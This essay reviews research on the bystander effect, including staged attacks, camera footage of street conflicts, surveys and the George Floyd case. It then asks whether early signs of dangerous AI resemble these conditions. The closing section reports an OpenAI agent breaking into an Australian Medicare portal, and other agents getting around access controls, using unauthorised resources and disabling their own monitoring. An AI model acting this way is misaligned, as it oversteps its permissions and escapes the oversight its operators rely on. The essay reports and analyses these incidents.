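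Tobias Greitemeyer, Fischer and two colleagues tested the first step in 2006. Urschler reports that people recognized high-danger emergencies faster than low-danger ones, felt more personal responsibility to intervene, and expected worse social consequences. The faster recognition fits the model's prediction, but the other findings are harder to interpret. A stronger sense of responsibility could weaken the bystander effect without any change in distress, and bad social consequences might follow from intervening as well as from standing by.

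The best evidence that distress drives helping is a 1977 experiment by Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio. They had earlier staged an accident in which a stack of chairs fell on somebody, and found that people whose hearts beat faster helped more often. In 1977 they staged a similar accident after telling some participants that a pill would arouse them and others that it would not. Participants in the first group could blame the pill for their racing hearts, and 55 percent of them helped, compared with 85 percent of the others.

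The percentages would be consistent with 20 people in each group, which would give the 30-point difference a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 57 points. Urschler also cites experiments in which arousal from exercise, fear or erotic films increased helping if people attributed it to the victim's need. This supports the model's claim about attribution. But the pill experiment compared two explanations for arousal, not people alone with people in groups, so it does not show that distress shrinks the bystander effect.

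A more serious emergency doesn't always bring more help, because it can also give people more reason not to help. When Piliavin and Piliavin had an actor collapse in the subway in 1972, 95 percent of people helped if he was not bleeding and 65 percent if he was. In *Racing to help* (2008), which drew on the arousal-cost-reward model, white participants' help for Black victims became slower and poorer relative to their help for white victims as staged emergencies became more severe. The participants also felt strong aversion in severe emergencies with Black victims.

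This makes the model hard to test against the 2006 experiment by Fischer and colleagues. If danger raises distress, lone witnesses should have helped more against the fierce attacker than against the slight one, but slightly fewer did (44 percent against 50). A defender of the model can reply that the fierce attacker raised the cost of stepping in as well as the cost of doing nothing, and that the two cancelled out. People with company would then have helped more against the fierce attacker because the confederate's shrug could make only the slight one seem harmless. This is plausible, but a model in which either cost can outweigh the other will fit almost any result unless researchers measure the costs separately.

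In Urschler's three studies, participants were more willing to intervene in scenarios they perceived as more dangerous, whether or not the victim seemed to blame. Greater willingness to accept negative consequences partly explained the increase, so people may tolerate more risk when the danger is greater. However, the studies measured intentions, and the findings concern overall willingness to help rather than the difference between people who are alone and people who are with others.

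### Does distress still work in company?

Distress can weaken the bystander effect only if it moves people to act while others are present, and the evidence for this is poor. In *The Subtlety of White Racism*, Johnson, Gaertner and Dovidio (1978) measured white participants' heart rates as they witnessed an accident to a Black or a white victim, alone or beside three passive confederates. People whose heart rates rose more also helped faster, but the researchers report this only for people who were alone.

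Participants who were alone helped Black and white victims equally often, while those with passive companions helped white victims more. Johnson and his colleagues thought the companions might be making participants doubt how serious the accident was when the victim was Black. To reduce that doubt, they let a second group see the accident on a television screen as well as hear it. The difference remained, and they concluded that white bystanders conformed more readily to the others' inactivity when the victim was Black. So a clear view did not remove the influence of passive companions, at least when the victim was Black.

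Ruud Hortensius and two colleagues tested people's readiness to act in four experiments, reported in *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency*. Participants watched one-second clips of a woman who either collapsed or stood up, with no, one or four people walking past. In three of the experiments, they then pressed a key as fast as they could when a green dot appeared. They also filled in a questionnaire that measured sympathy and personal distress, which is the tendency to feel upset and lose control when others are in trouble.

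With nobody else in the clip, the 30 students who took part in the first experiment generally responded faster to the collapse the more sympathetic or distress-prone they were. The two traits together accounted for about half of the variation between students. The picture changed once there were passers-by:

- In the second experiment, with 32 students, distress-prone people did not slow down significantly more than others as passers-by were added. People who habitually take others' perspectives did.
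- In the third, the researchers stimulated the motor cortex with a magnetic pulse and recorded the response of a thumb muscle. Among 20 people, those more prone to distress showed less readiness to move as the number of passers-by grew.
- In the fourth, with 50 people, distress-prone participants were slower when passers-by were present, but only while they were also memorising three two-digit numbers.

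If these results carry over to helping, people who are easily distressed are readier to act when alone but less ready when others are present, the opposite of what Fischer's group needs for its explanation. Hortensius and his colleagues suggest that distress first triggers an urge to fight, freeze or flee, and that sympathy, which leads to helping, develops more slowly. They cite earlier experiments in which an easy escape reduced helping among people acting from distress but not among those acting from sympathy.

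But pressing a key after a dot is very different from helping someone. The collapse was not dangerous to anyone watching, and the trait that mattered differed between experiments. A lasting tendency to feel distress is also different from the distress caused by a particular attack. The four experiments give reason to doubt that distress simply overrides the effect of other people being present, but they don't show that it fails to do so in an attack.

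### Allies against an attacker

According to the physical-support account, confronting an attacker is less risky with a companion who may join in. Fischer and colleagues use this to explain why the effect is weaker among male, naive and acquainted bystanders. Unlike the distress account, it gives no reason to expect a weaker effect in emergencies where force is useless, however clear or dangerous they are.

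Urschler cites Horowitz's 1971 experiment in support. Participants who believed they were among members of a competent service group helped more than people who were alone, while those who believed they were among random people helped less. But the experiment restricted communication, and companions who were out of sight and hearing would have been little help in a fight. Stalder's suggestion of a shared norm of helping fits the results better. Competence could also have reduced helping, since a witness might leave an emergency to people better qualified to handle it.

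The 43-point advantage for groups in Stalder's figures does not by itself establish a reversal either. If four witnesses each independently helped half the time, as often as a person alone, the victim's chance of being helped would still rise from 50 to 94 percent, a gain of 44 points.

### Emergencies that take more than one person

In the rational-choice account, a witness weighs the drawbacks of stepping in against the benefit to the victim, and considers how likely others are to act. Suppose there is one other witness, who helps with probability q. If one helper is enough, the first witness's help makes a difference only when the other does nothing, which has probability 1 − q. If the emergency takes two helpers, the first witness's help makes a difference only when the other helps too, which has probability q.

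| | Chance that a lone witness's help makes the difference | Same chance with a companion who helps 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One helper is enough | 100% | 40% |
| Two helpers are needed | 0% | 60% |

In the first row, the presence of others makes each person's help less valuable, which would produce the ordinary bystander effect. In the second, a lone witness has no practical reason to try but gains one when others are present, so the strict prediction is a reversal. These predictions don't depend on danger, so the bystander effect should disappear in a harmless emergency that takes two people to resolve and persist in a dangerous one that a single phone call would solve.

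*Rational bystanders* (Greitemeyer and Mügge, 2013) reports three studies in which the presence of others did not reduce helping when effective help required more than one person. The researchers' statistical analysis indicated that this was because people did not shift responsibility to the others. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main finding, because analyses of this kind usually rest on a correlation between how responsible people feel and how much they help. The paper does not report that the presence of others increased helping. If it made no difference, people who were alone must have helped about as often as those who were not, even though by a strictly rational calculation they had nothing to gain by helping.

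Children seem to respond to whether others could help. In *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations*, five-year-olds almost always helped an experimenter when they were alone, and helped significantly less when other bystanders were available to help. When a barrier kept the bystanders from helping, the children helped as readily as when they were alone. Adults may also consider what the others know. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports an experiment in which people took into account whether other bystanders knew that help was needed, and whether those bystanders knew that they knew it too. A person who is the only one aware of a problem is in practice alone, even if others are nearby.

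The confederate's refusal to get involved in the 2006 experiment is as hard to reconcile with this account as with the physical-support one. Participants could no longer expect the confederate's help, so those who faced the slight attacker should have acted much as if they were alone, but only one in 17 helped. If the fierce attacker was too much for one person, the refusal made stepping in pointless, yet 40 percent helped. Participants seem to have copied the confederate's judgement with the slight attacker and disregarded it with the fierce one, and the calculation explains neither response.

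### Being watched

According to the accountability explanation, bystanders can be an audience that rewards helping. People in a crowd normally feel anonymous, which makes them less likely to help. But Van Bommel and colleagues reasoned that if something reminds people that others can identify and judge them, a larger audience gives them more to gain from behaving well.

Students tried out what seemed to be a real online support forum. They saw five long messages from people in distress, including one who was considering suicide, and could reply to each or skip it. The screen showed either that the student was the only visitor or that 30 people were online. In the first experiment, with 85 students, some saw their own name in red while the other visitors' names were black. In the second, with 111, some sat in front of a webcam and had to check that it was on.

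| Condition | Average replies when alone | Average replies with others online | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in black | 2.95 | 1.86 | −0.65 |
| Name in red | 1.67 | 2.90 | +0.7 |
| No webcam | 2.50 | 1.59 | −0.55 |
| Webcam | 1.97 | 2.89 | +0.5 |

Both experiments found an ordinary bystander effect without the reminder and a reversal with it. The two reversals average to a g of about +0.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from +0.2 to +1.0. (The g values are calculated from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size.) This is better evidence of a reversal than any of the staged attacks provides, and helping posed no physical danger in either experiment.

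With others online, the red name and the webcam each raised the average by more than one reply, but the reversal also came from students who were alone, who wrote fewer replies when they had a red name or a webcam. This drop accounts for more than half of the swing in the first experiment and nearly a third in the second. In the first experiment, watched students with others online wrote no more replies than unwatched students who were alone, so being watched only offset the effect of having others present. Van Bommel and colleagues suggest that students who felt exposed but had no audience turned their attention inward and away from the person in distress.

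They acknowledge that they did not directly test whether concern for reputation caused the result, and that the reminders may have increased participation in general, whether or not it helped anybody. They also expect the effect to reverse if the audience disapproves of helping, which matches Schwartz and Gottlieb's conclusion about evaluation apprehension.

Van Bommel and colleagues present their findings as support for the arousal-cost-reward model, with reputation as one of the rewards. But the model predicted the reversal only after they added the assumption that an audience makes helping more rewarding. Distress played no part in the reversal, since students read the same messages in every condition.

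Even without danger, the effect can weaken when people feel watched, have a personal stake in the situation, or feel responsible for acting. Urschler describes a 2002 field experiment by Chekroun and Brauer in which people were less likely to object to someone drawing graffiti in a shopping-mall elevator when others were present. The presence of others made no difference when the offender littered a public park, which the researchers thought passers-by cared about more personally. In a 1988 experiment by Baumeister and colleagues, participants assigned to lead a group were more willing than ordinary members to intervene in a staged emergency because they felt more responsible.

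### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing fierce and slight attackers cannot separate the effects of distress and physical support, because a fierce attacker changes both. He makes the event more obviously an attack and more distressing to watch, but he also makes it riskier to step in alone, so an ally is more useful. Both explanations therefore predict a smaller gap in helping between people alone and people in company when the attacker is fierce. More experiments of this kind would measure that gap more precisely, but they would not show why it shrank.

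Fischer's group acknowledges that evidence on the process is limited. According to Urschler, researchers do not know whether they can induce pluralistic ignorance, diffusion of responsibility and evaluation apprehension separately, or whether the effects of the three differ in dangerous emergencies.

An experiment could show all participants the same film of a fierce attacker and vary only how they can help. In one version, they can help only by going into the next room and confronting him. In a second, they can press an alarm that brings a guard. The event is equally clear and distressing in both versions, but an ally is useful only in the first. The companion would be an actor who says nothing, since the refusal in the 2006 experiment made its result hard to interpret. A third version, with no attacker, would ask for help with a harmless task that takes two people, such as moving a heavy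 table.

| Explanation | Confront the attacker | Press an alarm | Harmless task for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and clarity | Small gap or none | Small gap or none | Ordinary bystander effect |
| Physical support | Small gap, or a reversal | Ordinary bystander effect | Ordinary bystander effect |
| Rational choice | Small gap or a reversal, if one person cannot manage alone | Ordinary bystander effect | Small gap, or a reversal |
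| Accountability | Depends on whether the companion can see the participant | Same | Same |

The alarm also makes helping safer, so nearly everyone might press it, which would hide any influence of other bystanders. Attaching a small penalty to pressing it, such as ending the session without payment, would reduce that risk. Showing some participants the slight attacker would test whether the presence of others discourages people from pressing the alarm at all. If it doesn't, a small difference between participants who are alone and those with others when the attacker is fierce would not show that danger weakens the bystander effect.

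The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 44 percent of people who are alone act against the fierce attacker in either version, that company has no effect on whether people confront him, and that it reduces use of the alarm by the average amount (g = −0.35), to 29 percent. Researchers would then need about 330 people in each of the four groups, or about 1,300 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that company has a different effect in the two versions. If company reduced use of the alarm as much as it reduced helping against the slight attacker in 2006, about 130 people in all would be enough.

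## Do the same conditions matter in real emergencies?

Experimenters can randomly assign people to face an emergency alone or with others, but they can't put anyone in serious danger. Security cameras record serious danger, but researchers can't randomly assign passers-by to be alone, and few people in a city centre are. Written scenarios allow random assignment, but the emergency is hypothetical and participants report only what they think they would do.

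| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Random assignment to company | Real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged experiment | Usually the individual's chance of helping | Usually | No |
| Camera footage, coded by incident | The victim's chance of being helped | No | Yes |
| Camera footage, coded by person | The individual's chance, in smaller and larger crowds | No | Yes |
| Written scenario | The individual's intention to help | Yes | No |
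| Case study of one emergency | What particular bystanders did | No | Yes |

The 2011 meta-analysis found a weaker effect in the field than in the laboratory. But it reviewed experiments, so its field emergencies were generally staged too.

### Conflicts on camera in three countries

Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied 219 public conflicts recorded by cameras in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. The camera operators were told to record every conflict they noticed, from heated arguments to serious violence. Coders counted bystanders as intervening if they tried to calm the conflict, such as by making pacifying gestures, stepping between the parties, pulling an aggressor away or comforting the victim.

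At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the conflicts. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by 10 percent (95% confidence interval 3 to 18). At that rate, ten more people would raise a victim's chance of help from 85 percent to about 94 percent.

Earlier estimates were lower. Philpot and colleagues cite one study of police files that found attempts at mediation in 10.8 percent of incidents, another that found intervention in 73.8 percent of assaults, and observations in bars that found calming interventions in 26 to 40 percent of cases. They suspect that police files and observers miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight. Their definition of help was also generous, since one open-handed gesture was enough, and some of the conflicts were only arguments, in which a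 gesture carries little risk. But the footage had no sound, so people who only spoke were not counted.

Bystanders intervened in all but 20 of the 219 conflicts, so every comparison in the study relies on a small number of cases without help. The odds of help did not differ significantly among the three countries, and a Bayesian test favoured no difference by about 17 to 1. But the confidence intervals were wide enough to include odds five times higher or lower than in Cape Town.

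The study agrees with the 1981 finding that victims can be more likely to get help when there are more witnesses, though the 1981 finding held only when the witnesses could not see one another. The researchers point out that their study does not test the bystander effect, because they analysed whether anybody helped in each conflict, not whether each person did.

How quickly the odds of help rose doesn't settle the matter either. About 23 percent of bystanders helped, or roughly four of 16. If every bystander had that chance of helping in any crowd, independently of the others, each extra person would cut the chance that nobody helps by 23 percent and raise the odds of help by at least 30 percent. The odds rose by only 10 percent per person, perhaps because bystanders were more inhibited in larger crowds. But they would also rise slowly if bystanders tended to join in after someone else had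 helped, or if some conflicts attracted many helpers and others none.

### Each person's chance in a Copenhagen crowd

Liebst and colleagues measured individual behavior in 81 police-reported assaults in central Copenhagen between 2010 and 2012. Somebody intervened in 85 percent of them. For each assault, coders recorded everyone who intervened and a random sample of those who did not, and the analysts weighted that sample to represent everyone who did not intervene.

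In Copenhagen, the odds that a given bystander intervened were 72 percent lower when about 26 more people were present, or roughly 5 percent lower for each extra person. If 30 percent of people intervene in a crowd of five, that implies about 11 percent in a crowd of 31. If bystanders act independently, the victim's chance of getting help would still be higher in the larger crowd, at 97 percent instead of 83. So the Copenhagen result is compatible with the one from three countries.

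This is the best field evidence that the ordinary bystander effect also occurs in real violence. But it compares larger crowds with smaller ones, whereas the experiments compare people in company with people alone. Adding onlookers to a crowd could make people less likely to act even if having one companion rather than none made them more likely to.

Liebst and colleagues suggest another explanation, helping saturation, in which a street fight may need only about three peacemakers, the number at which help levelled off in an earlier camera study. If exactly three people always stepped in, 60 percent of a crowd of five would help but only about 10 percent of a crowd of 31, even if people in the larger crowd were just as willing. That drop is steeper than the one in Copenhagen, so saturation could account for the whole result. Each extra bystander also made less difference as crowds grew, but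 inhibition and saturation would both produce that pattern. Researchers could distinguish the two by recording when each person steps in and checking whether others stop joining once a few have.

Knowing somebody in the fight mattered far more than the size of the crowd. The odds of intervening were about 20 times higher for people who had a social tie to one of the parties (95% confidence interval 10 to 42). Some of this difference may be an artefact, because coders might have inferred a tie from the intervention itself, although they used police files to settle doubtful cases. The analysis of crowd size controlled for these ties. Still, bystanders at a street fight are often friends of the fighters, whereas in most experiments the bystanders and the victim are strangers.

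Liebst and colleagues summarise two other field studies. One, based on interviews about conflicts, found an ordinary bystander effect. The other, based on camera footage of the aftermath of shop robberies, found a weak reversal, though the robbers had left by then. If danger reversed the effect, the reversal should have appeared in the Copenhagen assaults and not after the robberies. However, comforting a shop assistant is a different kind of help from separating two fighting men.

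### Does danger bring more help on the street?

Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues (2022), in *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?*, followed 80 filmed conflicts second by second until the first bystander stepped in. Intervention was 19 times more likely when there was danger than when there was none, but the severity of the danger made no detectable difference.

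"Danger" in this study meant aggression between the people in conflict. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers list three levels: aggressive gestures, then shoves, punches and kicks, then weapons or an attack on somebody on the ground. But their example of a moment without danger is a photograph of a man gesturing, so it is unclear where danger begins. Either way, a passer-by has little reason to step in before anyone turns aggressive. The factor of 19 therefore comes close to comparing emergencies with non-emergencies, and it may reflect how clear the need for help was as much as how dangerous the situation was.

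The similar response across severity levels fits an explanation based on clarity slightly better than one based on distress. Once punches make it clear that people are fighting, a kick to a man on the ground adds little clarity but should add distress. But the arousal-cost-reward model can also explain this result, because the kick makes stepping in look riskier too. With 80 conflicts, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between severity levels.

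The 2011 meta-analysis implies that the number of other people should matter less when there is danger. Lindegaard and colleagues tested a similar idea and found that the number of bystanders did not change the effect of danger. This is weak evidence against the 2011 finding because their sample was small and they tracked only the first person to help, so they measured how soon the victim got help from anyone.

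In the same article, they report that bystanders who intervened were rarely hurt, and that the harm was usually minor, such as a light push. Experiment participants who fear a fierce attacker may therefore overestimate the risk, at least in conflicts like those recorded on camera.

### Partner violence on paper

Written scenarios allow random assignment, which street footage does not. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, Nardi-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Prada and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,563 people in Spain, who read about a man's violence towards his partner. Of these, 806 were randomly assigned to read that they were the only witness and 752 that there were others. They answered on seven-point scales.

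| Rating | Only witness | Other witnesses | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the event | 6.53 | 6.34 | −0.21 |
| Own responsibility to act | 5.45 | 5.14 | −0.20 |
| Would help the victim | 6.42 | 6.31 | −0.10 |
| Would call the police | 6.01 | 5.91 | −0.07 |
| Would confront the man | 4.28 | 4.15 | −0.07 |
| Would ask others for help | 5.78 | 5.70 | −0.05 |
| Would do nothing because "it's not my business" | 1.48 | 1.65 | +0.16 |

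The g values are calculated from the published averages. The differences in severity, responsibility and "not my business" were statistically significant. All four helping intentions moved in the direction of the bystander effect, but none significantly. Unlike the staged attacks, this study was large enough for nonsignificant results to be informative. Each g has a margin of error of about 0.1, so an effect of −0.35 on any of these intentions is very unlikely.

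The first two rows match two steps in Latané and Darley's model, interpreting the event and taking responsibility for it. Small shifts in these steps should produce even smaller shifts in intentions to help. If the correlation between feeling responsible and intending to help were 0.4, a drop of 0.2 in responsibility would lower intention by 0.08, which is close to the observed drop.

Nardi-Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the bystander effect occurs only when people hold negative attitudes, such as the view that partner violence is a private matter, but their data do not show this. "It's not my business" was one of the answers that changed when other witnesses were present. To show that the effect depends on the attitude, they would have had to measure the attitude beforehand and compare people who held it with people who did not.

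The same participants also judged a robbery, which the researchers admit was really a theft. They rated the partner violence as more serious (6.44 versus 5.47), but other witnesses had about the same influence in both cases. This doesn't support the idea that a more serious event weakens the effect, though the events were hypothetical and nobody was in danger. An earlier test of the questionnaire, *The Questionnaire of Intention to Help in VAW Cases (QIHVC)*, also found that the number of witnesses had no significant effect on the intention to confront the perpetrator or call the police, but it had only about 115 participants.

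The larger problem is that intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. Participants who were the only witness averaged 6.42 out of 7 on "help the victim", which leaves little room for other witnesses to make a difference. Nardi-Rodríguez and colleagues note that up to 90 percent of people in Spain say they would help. Yet of about 102,000 calls to the country's main partner-violence hotline in 2022, none came from strangers and 2.3 percent came from other people outside the victim's family or inner circle. Some witnesses may have called the police instead. The study's participants were also self-selected through social media, and 79 percent were women.

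### Sexual violence and the company of friends

*A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* (Mainwaring, Gabbert and Scott, 2022) covers 85 studies, 17 of which examined the presence of other bystanders. Some of these found that it discouraged people from intervening, and others found that it encouraged them.

Opposite results are hard to explain by chance, and the reviewers offer two reasons for them. In every study that measured it, people who worried more about looking foolish in front of others were less likely to intervene. But people who were with friends were less afraid that the perpetrator would attack them. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* similarly reports that people more often expected to freeze or do nothing out of fear when they were the only witness.

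This agrees with the physical-support account. But the review's evidence on fear comes entirely from interviews, focus groups and other qualitative research, and it is mixed. In one study, people held back when they were with friends because they thought a group might escalate the situation. Seeing a perpetrator surrounded by his own friends also discouraged people from intervening. Bystanders stayed out of incidents that others were already handling, as the saturation explanation predicts.

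The finding on severity was more consistent. Across 13 studies, people were more likely to intervene when the behaviour was more severe. But this finding is about how likely people are to help overall, not about the bystander effect.

Mainwaring and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, so their review cannot be compared directly with the 2011 average of −0.35. Four-fifths of the studies they reviewed used university students, and about two-thirds of the quantitative studies measured intentions to help. The situations also differ from the standard experiment. At a student party, bystanders are often friends with each other, they may also be friends with the victim or perpetrator, and they may disagree about whether anything is wrong.

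### The bystanders to George Floyd's murder

There was little doubt about the danger in Minneapolis in May 2020, when police officer Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes while Floyd said he could not breathe. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reconstructs what the bystanders did from 12 videos, including recordings from phones, street cameras and the officers' body cameras.

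Eight bystanders, all strangers to George Floyd and to one another, made 205 verbal attempts to intervene in just under 12 minutes, 177 of them addressed to the police. The most common attempts were judgements about Floyd's condition or the officers' conduct, such as that he was not responsive. Questions and demands usually came later. One man, Donald Williams, made more than half of the attempts, while some other people at the scene made none.

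Nobody tried to pull Chauvin away. Officers treated the edge of the pavement as a boundary, and when Williams first stepped over it, Chauvin drew his pepper spray. Bystanders crossed it seven more times, and on several occasions one person moved and others followed without first speaking to one another. The formula for independent bystanders leaves out this kind of dependence.

When the attacker is a police officer, helping carries risks that the staged attacks did not test. An extra ally is useful in a struggle with a man in a car park, but may make little difference against officers who can lawfully use force and make arrests. Bystanders often turn to the police for help, but here the police were the danger. As one would expect in that position, the bystanders argued instead of fighting.

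A single case cannot show how any of them would have behaved alone. Charles McMillan, the first to speak, was for a time the only one there, and he kept speaking after others arrived. This is at least a counterexample to the idea that people always fall silent when other people are present.

Floyd's case also shows two limits of the 90.9 percent intervention rate. Coders working from silent street footage would have missed the 205 remarks, so the true rate in public conflicts may be higher. The camera studies also count attempts to help whether or not they succeed. Floyd died even though bystanders spoke up and Lane, one of the four officers, repeated their concerns to his colleagues five times, but did not press them.

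### The Collective Bystander project

The largest study of this kind is only beginning. The Collective Bystander project, led by VU Amsterdam professor Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard, has a European Research Council grant that runs from 2026 to 2031, according to the university. The researchers plan to analyze 4,000 clips of emergencies in Amsterdam and Cape Town and run experiments in virtual reality, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

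The project has not yet reported results. In a June 2026 VU Amsterdam interview, *Bystanders play a much more important role than is often assumed*, Lindegaard described the analysis as work to come. Based on her earlier footage, she said that bystanders in both cities react in similar ways and take on different roles without consulting one another, but that the mechanism "remains unclear". A March 2026 paper on Amsterdam street fights, *Affiliation as a Social Tension Buffer in the Aftermath of Street Fights*, uses similar footage but is about what people do after a fight ends.

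If bystanders stay out of 9 percent of the new conflicts, as in the earlier study, the project will have about 360 cases in which nobody helped, instead of 20. That would give much better estimates of how the victim's chance of getting help varies with the size of the crowd and the severity of the violence. Researchers could also test the saturation explanation with clips that record when each person steps in. The footage is less likely to show what people do when they are the only witness, unless the cameras also cover quiet streets.

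Researchers could make that comparison in virtual reality. In *Bystander Responses to a Violent Incident in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, 40 male supporters of Arsenal, an English football club, watched a life-size argument turn violent. They made more physical attempts to intervene when the victim was also an Arsenal supporter. The experiment did not vary the number of bystanders, but a similar one could vary both that number and whether the attacker was fierce or slight. The virtual bystanders, like confederates, would do only what the researchers had planned.

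## Which of these conditions do early signs of dangerous AI resemble?

Some writers on AI risk expect people to ignore warning signs of dangerous AI, as the groups in the smoke experiment ignored the smoke. Whether this is reasonable depends on which of the tested conditions those signs resemble, because the bystander effect was much weaker under some than others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He observed that people respond more readily to a ringing alarm than to smoke coming from under a door, even though the smoke is better evidence of a fire. He explained that when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else knows there may be a fire, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. He expected no such signal before artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities)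 and concluded that people who wait for one before starting work on safety will start too late.

Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, accepts that people act less on risks when others are watching. She thinks this slows concern but doesn't stop it, because evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few are willing to be embarrassed early. She also doubts alarms end a group's inaction. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room even while a fire alarm rang. A film of a few people is weak evidence, but it fits Ross and Braband's finding that a single passive companion reduced helping after a scream.

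Yudkowsky's word for the effect in these experiments, "blatant", fits the smoke experiment, where two calm actors produced a g of about −1.8, but the average effect in the 2011 meta-analysis was −0.35, about a fifth as large.

### Three warning signs

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running the agent internally without its usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

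- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a retrospective review of its agents' past runs.
- On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- Almost 36 hours later, the agency's cybersecurity team saw the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office heard about the breach.

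OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The second warning sign is a collection of cases that OpenAI has published since a July incident in which its models hacked another company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that there were 19 by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. Agents got around access controls, used resources without permission or weakened the systems that monitored them. OpenAI marked some cases as critical. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said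 that the behaviour in two cases where agents weakened monitoring could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

The third is an estimate of how fast AI is improving. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

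### Who the bystanders are

The victim, the attacker and the bystanders are obvious in an experiment but harder to identify in early cases of dangerous AI behavior. A company whose agent broke into a government website is not a bystander, and neither is that government. The bystanders are employees who come across the logs, rival firms, regulators, governments whose systems the agent left alone, and members of the public who read about it. Helping could mean reporting a problem, investigating it, passing a law or slowing development.

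The table compares what these people face with the conditions in the studies.

| Condition | Bystander effect weaker when | Medicare breach | OpenAI's published cases | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | the event is plainly an emergency | Clear as a break-in, less clear as a sign of worse | Events clear, meaning disputed | Unclear, with key evidence redacted |
| Danger to the observer | stepping in is dangerous | None | None | None now |
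| Perpetrator | an attacker is present | Known, but not present | Known, but not present | None |
| Cost of helping | the cost is physical | Work, money, political friction | Work, slower development | Lost revenue, lost ground to rivals |
| Seeing one another's reactions | companions are free to react | Nobody outside OpenAI for 83 days, then everyone | Public after disclosure | Public, but outsiders can't see what insiders saw |
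| Support from others | companions can join in | Strong within one government | Some, within the company | Weak among competitors |

The rows for danger, perpetrator and cost come from the 2011 meta-analysis, and each points towards a stronger bystander effect in all three cases. As in the meta-analysis, they amount to nearly the same finding counted three times.

The risks of reporting a misbehaving AI agent are not physical. An employee may lose a job or gain a reputation for overreacting, and a regulator may end up in a dispute with a large company. The fear of looking foolish is evaluation apprehension.

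Danger to oneself doesn't reliably overcome the influence of passive companions, at least when there is nobody to confront and the danger is open to doubt. The students in the smoke experiment were potential victims, yet they sat still in larger numbers than almost anyone else in this literature. So although an AI system that endangered everybody would also endanger the observers, that alone may not make its early signs resemble the dangerous emergencies.

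### Signs that could be harmless

The pessimistic reading rests mainly on clarity, and METR's estimate is about as ambiguous as a warning sign can be.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 has run at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

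The redacted material might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. The smoke in the waiting room grew thicker until it was hard to ignore, but if measurement gets worse as the models get better, this kind of evidence may stay ambiguous for longer.

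Even a precise figure would need interpreting. Someone who wants better software would welcome a doubling of the rate of progress, and would see it as a warning only if they also thought that AI that speeds up AI research could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

The published OpenAI cases are clearer, because the company describes what its agents did and calls some of the cases critical, but it is harder to tell what the behavior means. An agent that switches off a monitor may be evading oversight, or it may have read a routine instruction too broadly, and OpenAI's word "benign" suggests the harmless interpretation. In one case, OpenAI did not name the government whose website an agent had entered. Officials could not tell whether their own government was the victim, and officials who don't know that are less likely to feel responsible.

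Some people may not notice the signs at all. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI advances now arrive so often that casual observers see only steady progress, much as a race car seen from the trackside looks the same at 150 and 400 miles an hour. In Latané and Darley's five steps, this is a failure to notice, which can happen to a person who is alone. It would slow the response to AI warnings even without any bystander effect.

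### A breach with a named agent and a named victim

The Medicare breach fits the conditions for strong inhibition less well. It had an intruder, the intruder's owner and a victim, and the agency's staff confirmed the weakness in the portal five days after the email.

People in Australia acted on the breach, unlike the three students who stayed sitting in the smoke. About seven weeks after the prime minister's office heard of it, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, including an option to make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. Several Australian AI experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted.

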